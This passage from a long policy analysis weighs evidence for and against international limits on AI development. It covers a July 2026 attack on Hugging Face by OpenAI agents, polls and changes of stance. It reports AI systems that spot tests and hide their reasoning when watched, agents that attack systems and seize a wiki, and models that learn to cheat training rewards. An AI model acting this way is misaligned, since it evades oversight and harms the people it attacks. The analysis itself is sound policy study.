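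| Observation | Result that should move advocates of a strong regime | Result that should move sceptics | Do data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese inspectors test verification equipment together | It misses most planted violations or leaks secrets | It catches nearly all of them and reveals nothing about the models | No. Companies have run small pilots, but rivals have not run one together |
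| Someone discovers a covert programme that breaks an agreement | It had already reached the forbidden capability, or nobody could stop it | Inspectors found it early and other states stopped it | Only for nuclear and biological weapons |
| Inspectors gain powers they could misuse | Governments turn them against critics or business rivals and escape punishment | Years pass with few abuses, and courts correct those | Only from other kinds of surveillance and inspection |
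| Developers apply alignment methods to much stronger models | The methods keep working, even in tests the models can't recognise | Old faults return, or models learn to hide them | Some. Anthropic's fixes carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger |
| Investigators trace a serious accident to its causes | The developer would have made the same mistake without rivals | The developer skipped a known precaution to stay ahead | Partly. OpenAI staff reportedly warned before July that managers were rushing tests |
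| AI capabilities reach a long plateau | Models improve little for several years despite rising investment | No plateau comes, and AI does great harm before institutions adapt | Yes, and progress was speeding up in late 2026 |
| States test a limited agreement | One side hides an incident or ignores a warning | Both report incidents promptly, even embarrassing ones | No. The US-China channel is not yet working |
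| Developers pause and then resume | Investors leave and do not come back | Investment recovers within a year or two | No. Pauses in 2026 lasted weeks |

The joint verification pilot looks like the best of these tests. It needs no disaster or treaty, governments could finish it in a year or two, and neither side can be confident of the result. A pilot would show only whether the equipment works at known sites, so it should do less to change the minds of people who mainly fear secret laboratories.

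Some results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If nobody discovers a covert programme, there may be none, or it may be well hidden. If capabilities stop improving under a treaty, sceptics can say that they would have stopped anyway. A discovered violation supports both sides, since it shows that states break their promises and that others can catch them.

### The case for and against warning shots

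A warning shot is an AI disaster that frightens people but that they can recover from. Many people expect one to bring about the cooperation that arguments have not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, predicts that deadly military AI mistakes will happen "repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

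The theory behind this expectation has three steps:

1. A disaster raises both governments' estimates of the danger at the same time.
2. Voters begin to punish politicians who do nothing.
3. Each government sees that the disaster has frightened its rival too, and so has more reason to trust the rival's promise to hold back.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, these steps could be enough because a greater fear of catastrophe can turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

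History offers some support. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, states adopted a convention that requires them to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and it took effect the next month. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. But both measures are the lightest kind of regime, and Chernobyl led to no worldwide limit on reactors. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement in response to COVID-19 until May 2025. Fear can also produce rules that people later regret. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later spent years curbing the surveillance powers it had granted.

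Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Suicide Region*, a draft of his model of preemption. He argues that warning shots will not slow the race because, in his model, a catastrophe harms a state just as much whether it leads or follows.

A disaster might also make a state doubt that its own system is aligned, but in Tan's model only extreme doubt would stop it from rushing. In the earlier example, winning adds 1 to a state's payoff and deployment subtracts 0.1, so a state that puts the chance of alignment at 85 per cent gains 0.75 by leading. If an accident cut that chance to 50 per cent, it would still gain 0.4. It would stop rushing only if the chance fell below 10 per cent.

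An accident could even speed up the race if each side blamed the other's carelessness and concluded that it had to win for everyone's safety. Warnings have had this effect before. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk, who then tried to build a superintelligent AI himself and control as much of it as he could.

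Tan thinks a race can stop only if developers themselves bear more of the losses from a disaster. For example, a government could make a developer deposit a large sum and forfeit it if it released a system without an independent safety certificate. A warning shot could therefore help if it led governments to adopt such a rule.

### What happened after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was a mild test of both theories. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, called it a wake-up call for the industry. The British government had its AI Security Institute study the agents' behaviour and urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences, according to the Swedish report *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren* in Dagens PS. Neither measure placed restrictions on any developer.

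The companies did more than the governments at first. OpenAI paused some training and later shelved a model, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments. These steps slowed the companies down, which makes them better evidence than speeches. But they lasted only weeks, and neither company is obliged to pause again.

Governments mostly issued statements. The Call for Control, the White House accord, the Paris Call and the US-China incident channel all followed the attack, but none of them sets a binding limit on AI developers. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions the November understanding about military AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

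Some American lawmakers want binding limits. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. A separate proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model during a loss of control, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Even if Congress passed both, these national laws would leave China free to continue.

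The clearest binding measure of those months was the American rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. It slows a rival rather than AI itself, and it grew out of the dispute over chips, not the July attack. The Straits Times reported that Scott Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, which is the kind of reasoning Tan expects from a frightened government.

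So far, the governments have behaved much as Tan predicts, and the companies somewhat less so. In his model, when one developer pauses, others gain an opportunity. Yet Altman and Musk publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed it more cautiously. But endorsing a slower pace commits the companies to little, and they have not agreed on a common limit to how fast they develop AI.

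The test is also weak, because the July attack killed nobody and both theories predicted that such a small incident would produce little binding law so soon. Suppose the first theory gave a 5 per cent chance of a binding treaty by December and Tan's gave 1 per cent. If no treaty appeared, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should lower the first theory's probability only from 50 to 49 per cent. A disaster that killed thousands would be a much better test.

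A larger accident might also start a conflict before it led to cooperation. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A working incident channel would make cooperation after such an accident more likely, so its value depends partly on setting it up beforehand.

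### Polls on slowing or banning AI

Americans wanted AI development to slow down long before the attack. In 2023 the polling company YouGov ran two surveys for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and Vox covered them in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Roussel and colleagues cite another YouGov poll from that year and an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute. The main sources for autumn 2026 are Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the Los Angeles Times, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the Quinnipiac poll. The wording below follows the published reports.

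| Date | Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will cause human extinction? | 43% at least somewhat |
| August 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| September 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
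| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Should powerful AI pause, slow down, keep its pace or go faster? | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% faster |
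| October 2026 | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| October 2026 | ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | How high is the risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

Support for slowing down or pausing was 72 per cent in August 2023 and 77 per cent in September 2026. Support for preventing superintelligence went from 63 to 68 per cent. Five-point differences could easily come from the wording of the questions, and several of the polls' sponsors campaign on AI or favour particular policies. Most Americans probably already wanted restraint and still do, but the polls are poor evidence that the incidents changed many minds.

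The gap between Democrats and Republicans also varies by question. In the Data for Progress poll, 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the bill. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

None of these questions measured whether people would accept a treaty with China, foreign inspectors or higher prices. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A person can hold that view and still support a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would not affect most AI. But a campaigner for a ban and a president who refuses to slow down for fear of China can both cite the same surveys for support.

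### Who changed position, and why

Public changes of mind in 2025 and 2026 came mostly from people inside or close to the industry:

- **Dario Amodei** went from seeing little point in a pause in 2023 to calling for a slower pace in September 2026, because of AI's part in building its successors and the July attack.
- **Anthropic** moved the other way in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards.
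- **The AI Futures Project** shortened its timelines in November after METR's study of Anthropic.
- **Alexandr Wang**, now Meta's chief AI officer, helped write the 2025 strategy that relied on threats of sabotage to restrain rivals. In November 2026 he urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter" than they are, VOA reported.
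- **Donald Trump** abolished an AI safety review and then revived one in June 2026, before the attack. By November he accepted minimal guardrails and called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", but he still opposed any "globalist regulation".

Wang's essay shows why a change of tone is weak evidence of a change in policy. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that the essay did not commit Meta to slow down or ask the government to intervene.

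Paul Christiano's call for a slowdown is stronger, though he has not described it as a reversal. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to cheat, and that punishing them sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He would slow development now, until developers and governments have the security and institutions to slow it more sharply.

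The attack did not persuade everyone it affected. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called in August for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but would not back the proposal to let the government shut models down. In September he said that existing cyber laws are probably enough, Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*. Delangue can accept that the attack was serious and still doubt that new powers would have prevented it.

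Most of the people on this list who became more worried cited how fast AI is advancing or how it behaves, which is evidence about the danger of having no agreement. Hardly anyone cited new evidence that a treaty would work or that its enforcers could be trusted, and little such evidence exists. People who oppose a treaty because they expect cheating or tyranny therefore had little reason to change their minds in 2026, even if they believed every report about the incidents. Journalists are also more likely to cover insiders who become alarmed than those who become calmer, so the list may exaggerate the trend.

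### Evidence that is late or ambiguous

The safety tests that should settle the dispute about alignment are becoming harder to interpret. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

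Such a model would spoil the test that Eva and Felix agreed on. Suppose Eva decides that even if developers are heading for a loss of control, a model would hide its fault and give a clean result 85 per cent of the time. A clean result would then lower her estimate from 80 per cent to only 79, instead of to 64. This small change is reasonable, because a clean result is now almost as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Only a test that the model could not recognise would change her estimate more.

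People also disagree about what an accident is evidence of. OpenAI called the July attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hendrix (2026) writes in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers saw this description as an attempt to blame the AI for decisions that executives and engineers had made. If the AI's behaviour was the main cause, the attack supports the view that alignment is hard. If the company's decisions were the main cause, it supports stricter domestic liability at least as much as a treaty.

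Some evidence stays hidden for months. According to the Greek news site Enikos, which drew on a *New York Times* analysis, another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over an abandoned German-language programming wiki by May, but independent researchers presented the evidence only after reports of the July attack. The most convincing proof that developers can lose control of a superintelligence would be an actual loss of control.

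Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is heading for an irreversible disaster, and that clear proof would come in time in half of those cases. A government that waits for proof then has a 10 per cent chance of acting too late, while one that acts without proof has an 80 per cent chance of adopting protection it did not need. Evidence about the dangers of a global regime may take even longer to appear, because a government might abuse its inspection powers only decades after gaining them.

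### Agreeing on the tests in advance

People could reduce these problems by publishing in advance what would change their minds. A useful commitment includes the observation, the date, the judge and the resulting change of policy. For example, an advocate of training caps could promise to support only shared testing if, by the end of 2028, a joint American-Chinese pilot had missed more than half of the violations planted to test it. A sceptic could promise to support a two-year pause on large training runs if the pilot caught nine out of ten and leaked nothing.

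Existing statements fall short of this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely, but he did not say what would convince it. By contrast, Rodriguez explains that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, comes closer. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause. If it then failed to reach a deal with China, and China seemed determined to race, they would want it to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This condition for abandoning a pause needs a deadline and a way to judge China's determination. They also say they do not expect developers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence.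 If developers did, the case for a slowdown of many years would be much weaker.

Governments would need shared data to apply any threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI safety company Apollo Research wants developers to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. The United States and China would also have to agree on which incidents their channel covers. That is easier before an accident, when neither government knows which answer will embarrass it.
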